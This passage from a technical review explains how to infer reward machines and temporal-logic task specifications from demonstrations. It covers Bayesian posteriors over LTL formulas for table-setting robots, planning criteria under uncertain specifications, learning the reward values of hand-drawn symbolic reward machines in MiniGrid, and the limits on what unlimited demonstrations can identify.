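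The model also assumes that the expert acts at random for the rest of the episode once a trace can no longer pass, because every action then has the same value. A real expert who slips into lava would probably still try to get out. With four possible moves, the model gives each of those sensible actions a probability of only 1/4, which lowers the true task's likelihood relative to any candidate that explains them. A machine with graded rewards can avoid this by making a long stay in lava worse than a brief one.

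In return, specifications are easy to combine. To add a rule, the learner requires a trace to satisfy both the original task and the new rule. Adding rewards is less reliable. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues fitted an ordinary reward to demonstrations of recharging while avoiding lava, and the reward worked in the original grid with a discount factor of 0.69. When they removed one recharging tile, the best path under the same reward went through the lava. A specification that forbids lava also forbids it in the new grid, although an agent may still slip into it.

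### From a list of candidates to a posterior

These methods return a single best task, but some of them come close to computing a posterior. The 2017 experiment had 930 candidates, and calculating $q$ took 0.4 seconds for each, so calculating every $q$ would have taken about six minutes. Bayes' rule would then have given the exact posterior. The lattice search saved most of that time by skipping candidates that couldn't be the best, but some of those may have had substantial probability. The authors list summing over all the candidates as future work.

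DISS is further from producing a posterior. Like Topper and colleagues' search, it is built to find the best candidate, so the number of times it visits an automaton doesn't estimate that automaton's probability. But for any two automata the search has visited, the ratio of their $e^{-U}$ values, where $U$ is the energy, gives the correct odds under the assumed prior and expert model. A learner could therefore discard the duplicates, calculate $e^{-U}$ for each remaining automaton and divide by the total.

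The result would be a posterior over the visited automata only. If the search found two with equal energy and missed 98 others just as good, each of the two would get a probability of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.01. This could realistically happen, because many automata in the DISS experiment had the same energy. They differed only in rules that were not tested in the demonstrations, so surprise would not guide the search toward the rest of them.

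## A belief over temporal-logic tasks for setting a table: Shah and colleagues

After watching people set a dinner table, a robot may be left with several plausible versions of the task. The methods covered so far would pick the best one. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) instead estimate a probability for each version. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) turn all those probabilities into a single reward machine that the robot can plan with.

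### From a formula to a reward machine

Both papers write tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about how a trace unfolds over time. It combines event labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and a few operators for time. $\mathbf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ is true eventually, and $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that it is always true. $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ means that $q$ happens at some point and $p$ holds until then. "Coffee, then office" can be written as

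$$\mathbf{F}\,\text{office} \;\wedge\; (\neg\text{office}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{coffee}).$$

A program compiles the formula into an automaton by rewriting it after every step to express what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Each distinct formula this produces is a machine state.

| Still to satisfy | After coffee | After office | Reward on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| F office ∧ (¬office U coffee) | F office | False | (starting state) |
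| F office | F office | True | 0 |
| True | Episode over | Episode over | 1 |
| False | Episode over | Episode over | −1 |

With the rewards in the last column, the automaton is a reward machine. It is stricter than the one at the start of the report, because an agent that visits the office without coffee has failed for good, even if it goes back for the coffee. The more forgiving task is $\mathbf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{office})$. Some reward machines have no equivalent LTL formula. For example, a two-state machine can check whether the number of coffees is even, which LTL can't express.

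### Three templates and three priors

There are infinitely many LTL formulas, so Shah and colleagues consider only those built from three kinds of clause:

- something must always be true, such as keeping one's wrists away from the centrepiece;
- a subtask must eventually be completed, such as placing the fork;
- one subtask must not be completed before another, such as the small plate before the dinner plate.

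The second and third kinds can be conditional. For example, a dessert spoon may be required only if there is dessert. The learner knows the labelling function and the list of possible subtasks, and must infer which clauses belong to the task. The templates leave out alternatives ("coffee or tea"), repetition and the forgiving version of "coffee, then office".

Each candidate clause of the first two kinds has a prior probability of 0.8 of being in the formula, so it is four times as likely to be included as left out. Topper and colleagues' prior, by contrast, favours machines in which most labels have no effect. Shah and colleagues try three priors for the orderings. The last column of the table gives the number of possible orderings of the eight pieces in the dinner-table experiment.

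| Prior | Orderings it allows | Number for eight subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One sequence containing every subtask | 40,320 |
| 2 | Separate chains, with no order between chains | 394,353 |
| 3 | A forest, in which a subtask may have several independent successors | 4,782,969 |

The true dinner-table task requires the dinner plate, small plate and bowl to be placed in that order, because they are stacked, and lets the other pieces be placed in any order. Prior 1 can't express this. Prior 2 allows about 202 million formulas for the table, counting the choice of the other clauses.

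### A likelihood that counts clauses

Shah and colleagues compute the likelihood without modelling the expert's choices. A demonstration's likelihood is proportional to $2^N$ if it satisfies a formula with $N$ clauses, and a very small value $\varepsilon$ if it violates the formula. The most restrictive formula that fits all the demonstrations therefore has the highest likelihood. The reasoning is that a demonstration could satisfy or violate each clause, which gives $2^N$ combinations, so it is unlikely to satisfy every clause by accident. The idea comes from the "size principle" in psychology, under which examples count more in favour of a narrow concept than a broad one that also contains them.

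Compare two formulas for an errand:

- Unordered: $\mathbf{F}\,\text{coffee} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{office}$, with two clauses.
- Ordered: the same, with $\neg\text{office}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{coffee}$ as a third clause.

Prior 2 starts a new chain after each subtask with probability 0.3, so it gives the unordered version a prior probability of 0.30 and "coffee before office" 0.35. If the expert gets coffee first in five demonstrations, each one doubles the odds of the ordered formula, so the posterior odds are $2^5 \times 0.35/0.30 \approx 37$ to 1. Shah and colleagues also tested a flat likelihood that gives every satisfied formula the same value. Under that likelihood, the odds would stay at 1.17 to 1 however many demonstrations there were.

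Shah and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ so that one violation cancels four satisfying demonstrations. No formula in this example has more than three clauses, so four satisfying demonstrations contribute a factor of at most $2^{12}$, and $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-12}$. (The paper prints the logarithm of $2^{12}$ as the value of $\varepsilon$, which makes sense only as a penalty on the log scale.) A single demonstration in which the expert visits the office first therefore multiplies the odds of the ordered formula by $2^{-12}/2^2 = 2^{-14}$. It would take 14 more coffee-first demonstrations to offset it.

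This likelihood doesn't require planning, environment dynamics, $\beta$ or a record of actions. Not needing actions is a practical advantage when the demonstrators are people moving dishes. But the likelihood ignores how hard the environment makes each task. The table compares it with the Boltzmann likelihood in three buildings, after the expert has taken the route past the coffee five times. The candidate tasks are "coffee, then office" and "office", and $\beta$ is 10.

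| Building | Likelihood ratio for coffee, Boltzmann | Likelihood ratio for coffee, clause count |
|---|---|---|
| Every route passes the coffee | 1 | 32 |
| One of two equally short routes passes it | 32 | 32 |
| The coffee is on a detour of 4 steps instead of 2 | about 5,800 | 32 |

The two likelihoods agree only when an expert with no interest in coffee would walk past it half the time. The clause count overstates the evidence in the first building, where there is none, and leaves out most of it in the third.

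Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations*, say that for a near-perfect demonstrator, their likelihood is identical to that of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. The earlier likelihood also rewards restrictive tasks, but it measures restrictiveness by the success rate $q$ of random actions. The two match if $q = 2^{-N}$, which holds when random actions satisfy each of the $N$ clauses independently with probability 1/2.

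Clauses are often far from independent. A chain of eight subtasks contains 28 pairwise orders, so a demonstration that follows it multiplies the chain's likelihood by $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, although a random ordering would follow the chain with probability 1/40,320. Some clauses are redundant. "No office until coffee" already implies that the agent eventually gets coffee, so adding $\mathbf{F}\,\text{coffee}$ doesn't change the task, but it still doubles the likelihood with every demonstration. The resulting posterior can be much narrower than the evidence justifies.

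### Results in simulation

Shah and colleagues sample formulas with Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes Ramachandran and Amir's sampler. They draw 10,000 samples, discard the first 100 and use each formula's frequency as its posterior probability. A run took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

They measure success by the Jaccard index, which is the number of clauses that the inferred and true formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. The true dinner-table formula has 12 clauses (one about the centrepiece, eight about placing pieces and three about the order of placement). An inferred formula with one unnecessary ordering clause scores 12/13 and one that lacks a necessary ordering clause scores 11/12, both about 0.92, but only the second would let the robot put the bowl down before the plate that belongs under it.

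In the simulations, a programmed agent visited points on a map and avoided threats whose positions changed between demonstrations. When it visited four points in a fixed order, the clause-counting likelihood concentrated the posterior on fewer formulas as demonstrations accumulated. The flat likelihood didn't, and it left a higher share of the probability on simple, uninformative formulas. In a second scenario, three of the five points had a fixed order. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable under both prior 2 and prior 3. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the 2023 paper, adds a third scenario with no required order, in which the true formula was the most probable from ten demonstrations onwards.

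An older method that searches formulas from shortest to longest did much worse. With three clauses it finished in 33 minutes without finding any of the three kinds of behaviour, and with five it didn't finish in 24 hours. Like most methods for learning temporal formulas, it also needs examples of failure. *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* points out that asking a demonstrator for failures can be unsafe.

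Prior 3 did worse than prior 2 in the first scenario, where it had still not recovered all the correct orders after 30 demonstrations. In other scenarios it tended to add orders that the task didn't require. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards long chains, but their printed settings imply the opposite. With five subtasks, prior 3 puts an order on only about 1.3 of the 10 pairs on average, compared with 5.2 for prior 2. The extra orders may instead arise because forests are more flexible. If the mug happens to follow the dinner plate in every demonstration, a forest can add that one order, whereas a chain that contains both must also fix the mug's position relative to the small plate and the bowl.

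### Seventy-one dinner tables

For the real task, six people set a table in several configurations while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the demonstrators' wrists. This produced 71 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues ran the inference on random subsets of different sizes. With prior 2, the true formula was always among the five most probable.

With prior 3, the inferred formulas contained extra ordering constraints. The most probable formula from all 71 demonstrations required the fork to come before the spoon, which was true in 67 of them. This is strange given the penalty for violations. Up to 37 clauses are possible in this task, so a violation should score $2^{-148}$. Adding the fork rule to the true formula would then double the likelihood 67 times but halve it 640 times, so the formula without the rule should have been far more probable. Either the sampler never found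 that formula, or the penalty in the code was milder than the one described. If the code used the printed value of $\varepsilon$ (about 103) directly as a likelihood, adding the fork rule would increase the total likelihood by about 46 doublings.

The experiments in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* test the method on tasks that people already know how to do. One peer reviewer noted that this differs from the paper's motivation, which is that people can often tell whether a task has been done correctly before they can do it themselves.

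The 2021 paper comes closer to that motivation with simulated air-combat exercises, where an expert judged whether each of three mission objectives had been achieved. It also extends the likelihood to labelled failures. A failure gives little evidence about how restrictive the task is, because violating any one clause is enough to cause it. There were only 24 exercises. On held-out exercises, the inferred formulas had F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 for the three objectives, compared with 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48 for neural networks, which had learned to predict the most common outcome every time. The formulas were also readable enough for a person to spot their mistakes. For the objective of losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft, the formula required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which was irrelevant to the objective but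 usually happened in the successful exercises.

### One reward for several formulas

A larger machine can run two reward machines side by side and output the average of their rewards, even though the two can't be averaged state by state, as Topper and colleagues noted. Shah and colleagues build this larger machine by tracking what each formula still requires.

In their example, both formulas require the agent to avoid a threat. The first has probability 0.3 and also requires the agent to visit point 1 and then point 2. The second has probability 0.7 and requires only a visit to point 2. Each formula adds its probability to the reward if satisfied and subtracts it if violated. Visiting both points in order gives a reward of 1. Going straight to point 2 satisfies only the second formula and gives $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, and touching the threat first gives −1. The formulas' separate machines have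 four and three states, but only five of the 12 combinations can occur. In the worst case, the number of combined states still grows exponentially with the number of formulas.

The average is one of four criteria that Shah and colleagues offer for acting on a belief:

- **Most likely:** satisfy the most probable formula and ignore the rest.
- **Maximum coverage:** satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
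- **Minimum regret:** maximise the probability-weighted average described above.
- **Chance constrained:** keep the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches $1-\delta$, then maximise the weighted sum over those.

Suppose the learner assigns probability 0.6 to "place the plate and the fork", 0.3 to "place both, plate first" and 0.1 to "place both, fork first". The robot has to choose which piece to place first.

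| Criterion | Score, plate first | Score, fork first |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum coverage | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum regret | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.1$ | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.4$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The most likely formula allows either order, so a robot that follows it might place the fork first and take a 30% risk of being wrong. Placing the plate first reduces the risk to 10%. The minimum-regret criterion scores placing the plate first higher because it scores a plan as $2P - 1$, where $P$ is the probability that the plan satisfies the true formula. Despite its name, the criterion simply maximises the chance of success.

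The criteria can also conflict, for example if the probabilities stay the same but the formulas are "place the fork and no spoon" (0.6), "place the spoon" (0.3) and "place the fork and the spoon" (0.1). Under maximum coverage, the robot places both pieces because this satisfies two of the three formulas, although it has only a 40% chance of being right. Under minimum regret, it places the fork alone, with a 60% chance of being right. The chance-constrained criterion with $\delta = 0.1$ keeps the first two formulas, which are incompatible, and the robot again places the fork alone. It then has a 40% chance of failing, well above the 10% bound set by $\delta$, which holds only if the robot can satisfy all the formulas kept.

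Maximum coverage makes sense when each formula comes from a different expert and all should carry equal weight. It is a poor choice for an inferred belief, because a task expressed both with and without a redundant clause would count twice. Shah and colleagues recommend minimum regret for beliefs inferred from demonstrations, and the other two criteria when computing power is limited.

### The robot sets the table

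For the robot experiment, Shah and colleagues used the dinner-table posterior inferred from 30 demonstrations because it was the most uncertain. It contained 25 formulas. Their similarity to the true formula averaged 85%, and the true formula was only the fourth most probable. Shah and colleagues trained a policy in simulation for each of three criteria, one of them at two values of $\delta$. They ran each policy 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation. The eight pieces can be placed in 6,720 correct orders.

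| Criterion | Formulas used | Machine states | Successes on the robot (of 20) | Successes in simulation (of 20,000) | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 20 | 19,997 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.1$ | 4 | 449 | 20 | 19,995 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.3$ | 3 | 353 | 20 | 19,987 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 12 | 9,920 | 10,215 |

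These results are good evidence for keeping more than the MAP estimate. The most probable formula lacked a necessary ordering constraint, and the robot that followed it failed about half the time, roughly what one would expect if it placed two pieces in random order. Using the whole belief almost eliminated the failures. A few formulas were enough. With $\delta = 0.3$, the robot used three formulas and succeeded even though none was the true one, evidently because together they contained the constraints that mattered.

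This caution made the robot's behavior less varied. Under minimum regret, it used fewer than a third of the correct orders because it also obeyed unnecessary rules from formulas that were probably wrong. Obeying unnecessary rules is harmless when setting a table, but hedging would do more harm in a task where such a rule wasted time or ruled out the only available route.

The policies' success doesn't show whether the posterior probabilities were accurate. Most of the plausible rules were compatible, so the robot could follow nearly all of them whatever their exact probabilities. Where rules conflict, as with the fork and the spoon, the robot's behavior depends on those probabilities, which come from a likelihood computed by counting clauses.

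*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) applies the same belief-based planning to interactive training. More informative demonstrations could also narrow the belief, and the 2023 paper describes an extension by Sobti and colleagues that varies the environment to get them from the expert. For example, a learner unsure about the order of the fork and the spoon could put the fork out of easy reach and see whether people still place it first.

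### Bringing the environment back in

Araki, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Policies by Learning Rules*, use a variational model that covers formulas, propositions (the event labels) and trajectories together. Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation, adjusting the parameters of a distribution from a simpler family until it is as close as possible to the posterior. This is often faster than sampling, but the usual version tends to settle on one peak of the posterior and understate the spread. A belief over formulas could then lose the less probable alternatives that helped the robot at the dinner table.

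In a related thesis, *Learning to Plan by Learning Rules*, Araki (2021) infers a distribution over LTL formulas from expert trajectories and a model of the low-level environment. The difficulty of a task can therefore affect the inference, unlike when the learner only counts clauses. Planning has two levels. An automaton represents the rules, and reusable skills called options carry out the subtasks. Because the options can be combined in any order, the planner can adapt to a changed rule without relearning everything. Scoring many candidate formulas should also take less computation, since they can share the options and differ only in the automaton. In earlier work, Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues learned from low-level trajectories alone and tested the method on a robot that packed a lunchbox and opened a cabinet.

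More recently, Roy, Pote, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications For Stochastic Systems*, extended formula learning to formulas that include probabilities, such as "the agent delivers the coffee with probability at least 0.9". Their algorithm takes a set of Markov chains (complete models of random behaviour), each labelled positive or negative, and looks for a concise formula that separates the two groups. To use it on demonstrations, a learner would first have to estimate a chain from each expert's behaviour and find examples of unacceptable behaviour. It would then get a formula rather than a belief over formulas.

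## Inferring only the rewards of a hand-drawn machine: Zhou and Li (2022)

Someone who can draw a reward machine for a task may still not know what rewards to write on it, and small mistakes can matter a lot. Suppose an agent gets 0.5 for picking up a key and loses 0.3 for dropping it unused. Every time it drops the key and picks it up again, it gains 0.2, so it may do this forever and never open the door. Zhou and Li (2022) describe this problem in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* and propose that a person write the structure of the reward as a program and a learner infer the numbers from demonstrations. Their other 2022 paper, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, applies the same idea to reward machines.

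### A machine with holes

An ordinary reward machine reads one event label at a time, whereas the transitions of a symbolic reward machine can depend on the whole trajectory so far. Each transition has a guard, which is a yes-or-no test on the trajectory, and a reward, which is a function of the trajectory. If no guard is true, the machine stays in its current state and usually gives a reward of 0. Guards and rewards may contain unknown numbers, called holes. The designer can also constrain the holes, for example by requiring that the reward for picking up the key and the (negative) reward for dropping it unused add up to at most zero.

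Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that this definition is too permissive, because a reward function that can read the whole trajectory doesn't need a machine. They use the same name for a simpler machine whose guards test only the current environment state. Their learner also finds the machine's structure by itself, but from observed rewards rather than demonstrations.

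Zhou and Li illustrate their version with KeyCorridor, a task from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds. The agent must find a key in one of several rooms, unlock the door of another, drop the key to free its hands, and pick up a ball. It sees at most the 7-by-7 block of tiles in front of it, and by default it gets a reward only at the end.

Zhou and Li first tried an ordinary reward machine with eight hand-picked reward values, and the agents they trained with it achieved nothing in 5 million steps. Adding counters to the machine while keeping the same eight values helped, and changing two of the values helped further. The values inferred from demonstrations worked best.

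The counters solve a problem with doors. The agent must open doors to find the key, but a fixed reward for each opening would encourage it to keep opening doors instead. Let $n$ be the number of openings so far, including the current one. Let $d$ be the reward for an opening, $c$ the negative reward for closing a door, and $k$ the reward for finding the key. The machine pays for an opening only if

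$$n(c - d) + k > 0.$$

With $k = 1$, $d = 0.1$ and $c = -0.1$, the agent receives 0.1 for each of the first four door openings and nothing for the fifth. When it finds the key, the machine subtracts the 0.4 already given from 1 and gives the remaining 0.6. The door rewards are therefore part of the key's reward given early, and opening more doors can't raise the total above 1.

### Why gradient descent fails

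The door rule also shows why the learner can't fit the holes by gradient descent. The fifth opening earns nothing at $k = 1$ and 0.1 at $k = 1.01$. On either side of this jump, a small change in $k$ has no effect on the guard, so a gradient can't be used to find the right threshold. Holes that appear only in the rewards don't cause this problem, because the total reward is linear in them.

Training also poses a practical problem, because neural networks usually learn from small batches of separate steps, but here the reward for a step depends on everything before it.

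### A neural reward as go-between

Zhou and Li's solution is to fit a neural reward $f(s,a)$ to the demonstrations and fit the machine to the neural reward. The learner also keeps a Gaussian distribution $q$ over the hole values and a policy $\pi_A$ for an agent that practises the task. It repeats these steps:

1. Let the agent act in the environment, and improve its policy using the rewards of the most likely machine, whose holes are set to the mean of $q$.
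2. Draw 16 sets of hole values from $q$, and calculate what each of the 16 machines would pay along the trajectories.
3. Train $f$ to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, while keeping it close to the sampled machines' rewards.
4. Adjust $q$ to favour hole values whose rewards are close to $f$.

Step 3 uses a discriminator, a function that estimates the probability that a step came from the expert. Its form is one that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) analyse in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

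$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi_A(a \mid s)}.$$

If the agent takes an action with probability 0.2 and $e^f$ is 0.8, the discriminator gives a probability of 0.8 that the step is the expert's. As the agent improves, its steps become harder to distinguish from the expert's.

Step 4 avoids differentiating the machine by using the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{h\sim q}[\text{error}(h)] = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim q}\big[\text{error}(h)\,\nabla \log q(h)\big],$$

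where $h$ is a set of hole values and the gradient is with respect to the mean and variance of $q$. The right-hand side needs only the error of each sampled machine and the gradient of a Gaussian density. The learner can try hole values on both sides of a threshold and move towards whichever fits better.

Scoring a candidate takes far less work than in Topper and colleagues' search because it doesn't require solving a planning problem. The learner can count the door openings in each trajectory once and reuse the counts for all 16 machines. It doesn't need a model of the environment, but the agent must be able to practise in it.

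### The variational objective

These steps approximately maximise a single objective. Each trajectory has a tag, "expert" or "agent", and the tags play the part of the data. The model treats the reward behind each step as the machine's reward plus standard normal noise $\epsilon$. If $r_h(\tau_{\le t})$ is the reward that the machine with hole values $h$ pays at step $t$ of trajectory $\tau$, then

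$$\log p(\text{tags}) \;\ge\; \max_f\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[J(f+\epsilon)\big] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_t \big(r_h(\tau_{\le t}) - f(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\Big\} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Here $J$ is the average log-probability of tagging an expert trajectory and an agent trajectory correctly. The squared error measures how far the machines are from the neural reward. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $q$ from the prior $p$, which is uniform over the hole values that satisfy the constraints. (The main text prints this term with a plus sign, as does the first line of the derivation in the appendix, but the next line has the correct minus. The squared error also requires independent noise at each step, whereas the paper describes one noise value shared by the whole trajectory.)

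A Gaussian gives some probability to every value, including forbidden ones, which makes the last term infinite. Zhou and Li replace that term with a penalty that applies only if the mean of $q$ breaks a constraint, plus a small bonus for keeping $q$ spread out. If the mean lies exactly on the boundary of a constraint such as "at most zero", half of the machines drawn from $q$ violate that constraint.

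### What the neural reward can tell the machine

The tagging term $J$ does not contain $h$, so the demonstrations influence the holes mainly through $f$. This is a weakness because $f$ doesn't estimate the expert's reward. Fu and colleagues show that at the optimum $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, which measures how good each action is compared with the alternatives.

In the delivery task at $\beta = 10$, an expert with machine A ("coffee, then office") would have $f = -0.001$ for taking the detour and $f = -6.56$ for going direct. Every later step would have $f = 0$, since the expert has no choices left. Machine A gives a reward only on arrival at the office with coffee, and $f$ is the same there as in the corridor. The squared error would therefore barely constrain the size of that reward.

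Zhou and Li subtract a learned constant from the machine's rewards before the comparison, because a log-probability is never positive, but this can't restore the missing information. In practice, $f$ may not reach this optimum, because the learner also pulls it towards the machines' rewards. Even so, the constraints probably have to supply much of the information that the demonstrations don't.

### Three MiniGrid tasks

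Zhou and Li tested the method on KeyCorridor, the easier DoorKey and the harder ObstructedMaze. In DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In ObstructedMaze, the keys are inside boxes, and balls block the locked doors. The positions of objects and doors vary between episodes. The learner had 10 demonstrations of each task.

| | DoorKey | KeyCorridor | ObstructedMaze |
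|---|---|---|---|
| Where the learner inferred the rewards | 8×8 grid | 7×7 grid | 2 rooms |
| Where new agents then used them | 16×16 grid | 10×10 and 16×16 grids | 9 rooms |
| Inference without constraints | Succeeds, but more slowly | Fails | Fails |
| Inference with sign constraints only | – | Succeeds, in fewer steps | Succeeds |

On all three tasks, the method needed fewer environment steps to train a good policy than the same reinforcement-learning algorithms did with the default reward. GAIL and GAN-GCL, two adversarial methods that learn from demonstrations without a machine, had returns close to zero. The inferred rewards also helped new agents train faster in the larger environments.

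The comparison with GAIL and GAN-GCL mostly shows the value of the hand-drawn structure, which neither method had. A better test of the inference is to keep the structure and constraints and fill the holes at random. Zhou and Li tried three random sets of values each for DoorKey and KeyCorridor, in large environments. In DoorKey the agents learned something, but much less than with the inferred values. In KeyCorridor they learned nothing, while an agent with the inferred values did well, though it learned about as slowly as one with the default reward. The demonstrations therefore added something to the structure and constraints.

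The method performed nearly as well with one demonstration as with ten. With one, it still reached an average return of 0.8 in DoorKey and KeyCorridor and 0.7 in ObstructedMaze, where the maximum is about 1, without needing many more steps. The performance of Zhou and Li's earlier method for reward programs dropped sharply on ObstructedMaze with fewer than six demonstrations.

The designer also seems to supply much of the information about the numbers. The learner failed on both harder tasks without constraints, but succeeded on both when given only the sign of each hole. KeyCorridor has eight holes, so their signs select one combination out of 256. The remaining constraints, which compare holes with each other, were unnecessary, and Zhou and Li suggest that in KeyCorridor these constraints excluded some good values. Signs alone don't rule out the trick of dropping the key and picking it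 up again, so the learner evidently found values that avoided it or made it unattractive.

The structure is harder to get right. Zhou and Li designed three machines for ObstructedMaze, and the one that did best with two rooms did worst with nine. That machine reviews past steps and keeps rewards only for those that led to unlocking a door, which may leave too few rewards to learn from in a large maze. Zhou and Li used one of the other designs for their main transfer result. Good performance where the demonstrations took place is therefore weak evidence that a design will transfer.

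### How Bayesian the answer is

The method returns a distribution over hole values, but the agent trains only on its mean. This loses nothing for holes that appear only in rewards, because the average reward over all the machines is then the reward of the machine with the mean hole values, and Ramachandran and Amir's argument for the posterior mean applies. For holes in guards, these two rewards can differ. In the door example, suppose $q$ has mean 1 for the key reward $k$, and $d$ and $c$ are fixed. Half of the sampled machines give a reward of 0.1 for the fifth opening, so the average reward is 0.05, but the machine with $k = 1$ gives none. Jeon, Seo and Kim (2018), whose *A Bayesian Approach to Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* Zhou and Li build on, average over their posterior when training the policy and report that this greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

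The spread of $q$ is less trustworthy than its mean. A posterior should narrow as demonstrations accumulate, but Zhou and Li's objective averages over demonstrations, so ten identical ones would give the same $q$ as one. Zhou and Li also weight the bonus for spread by 0.01 instead of the standard 1. This is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power 100, the opposite of Topper and colleagues' tempering. Near a smooth peak, it makes the Gaussian about a tenth as wide.

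The Gaussian also treats the holes as independent. If the data determined the sum of two rewards but not how to divide it between them, $q$ would give a narrow range for each and would not show the trade-off. Some changes to the rewards leave behaviour unchanged, and $q$ could not properly represent the resulting uncertainty either. Zhou and Li do not test whether the true values fall within the range $q$ predicts.

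Learning the rewards can't correct a machine whose structure is wrong. If the designer of a delivery robot draws a machine with one state that rewards reaching the office, the learner can change the size of the reward but can't make it depend on whether the robot has coffee. It will still return a Gaussian, possibly a narrow one. A large remaining gap between the machine and the neural reward isn't reliable evidence of the mistake, because a machine that rewards only a few events will have such a gap even if its structure is right. Detecting the mistake would require comparing structures, with a prior over them like the one Topper and colleagues use.

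Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do without the designer by inferring the machine's structure before its rewards. The learner uses local search to find a machine whose states best narrow down which event label comes next. It then fixes that structure and uses maximum entropy to fit a reward for each label in each machine state. In the office grid, this succeeded on four delivery and patrol tasks where two methods without memory failed. With a simulated robot arm, it succeeded on three of four tasks and failed on one that needs seven machine states. However, a machine that predicts labels well may describe the expert's route in addition to the task. For delivering both coffee and mail, the learner found six states where four are enough, partly because the expert happened to pass a labelled location on the way to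 the coffee. The method keeps only one structure and can't revise it while fitting the rewards, so the inferred rewards don't reflect uncertainty about the structure.

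## What unlimited demonstrations can determine: Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025)

Saqur and colleagues' learner fixes a reward machine's structure before fitting the rewards, with no guarantee that the structure is right. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) use the same order but prove what their learner will find. The proof assumes that the learner has the expert's exact action probabilities, which in practice would take unlimited demonstrations to obtain. No method that learns from this expert's behaviour alone can resolve any uncertainty that remains under that assumption.

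### The prefix tree policy

The expert chooses actions from $\pi(a \mid s,u)$. An observer can't see the machine state $u$, but can see the label history $\sigma$ that led to it. Shehab and colleagues therefore describe the expert by a prefix tree policy, a table that gives the probability of each action for every environment state and every label history that can lead there:

$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a \mid s,\sigma) = \pi\big(a \mid s,\ \delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)\big).$$

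Here $\delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)$ is the state the machine reaches after reading all of $\sigma$. The histories form a tree because each one branches into histories one label longer. In the corridor with coffee at the west end and an office at the east end, the middle cell has many entries in this table. The expert probably goes west from there after a history without coffee and east after one with coffee.

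Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if they give the same table. The expert follows the soft Bellman equations given earlier, with discounting and no fixed end to the episode. Machines that assign the same rewards to the same labels are always policy-equivalent, but many machines that assign different rewards are too.

For example, suppose that in the delivery task the coffee is in cell X, two steps from the junction. Under a one-state machine that gives a reward of 0.81 for coffee and 0 for the office, the detour has value $0.9^2 \times 0.81 = 0.6561$, the same as under "coffee, then office". The direct route has value 0 under both. The expert's only decision is at the junction, so the two machines give the same table.

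### Where the posterior stops

The likelihood of a demonstration is a product of entries from the table, so demonstrations never change the odds between two policy-equivalent machines. If the prior favours the one-state coffee machine over "coffee, then office" by 3 to 1, the odds are still 3 to 1 after five million trips.

If two machines are not equivalent, their tables differ in at least one entry. The modelled expert gives every action some probability, so it will sooner or later come back to that entry, and the evidence against the wrong machine keeps growing. With a finite list of candidates that includes the true machine $R^*$, and with long enough episodes, the posterior therefore tends to

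$$P(R \mid D) \;\to\; \frac{P(R)}{\sum_{R' \sim R^*} P(R')}$$

for each machine $R$ that is equivalent to $R^*$, and to 0 for the rest. The sum runs over all the machines equivalent to $R^*$.

Some of the remaining uncertainty is only about state names. In a four-state machine, the three states other than the starting one can be labeled in $3! = 6$ ways without changing the task. The entropy of a posterior over transition tables therefore cannot fall below $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits, even when the learner knows the task perfectly, unless the learner first sums the probabilities of tables that differ only in their labels.

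### Potentials on machine states

The rewards themselves are another source of equivalent machines. Choose any number $\Phi(u)$ for each machine state, called its potential, and change the rewards to

$$\delta_r'(u,\ell) = \delta_r(u,\ell) + \gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u), \qquad u' = \delta_u(u,\ell).$$

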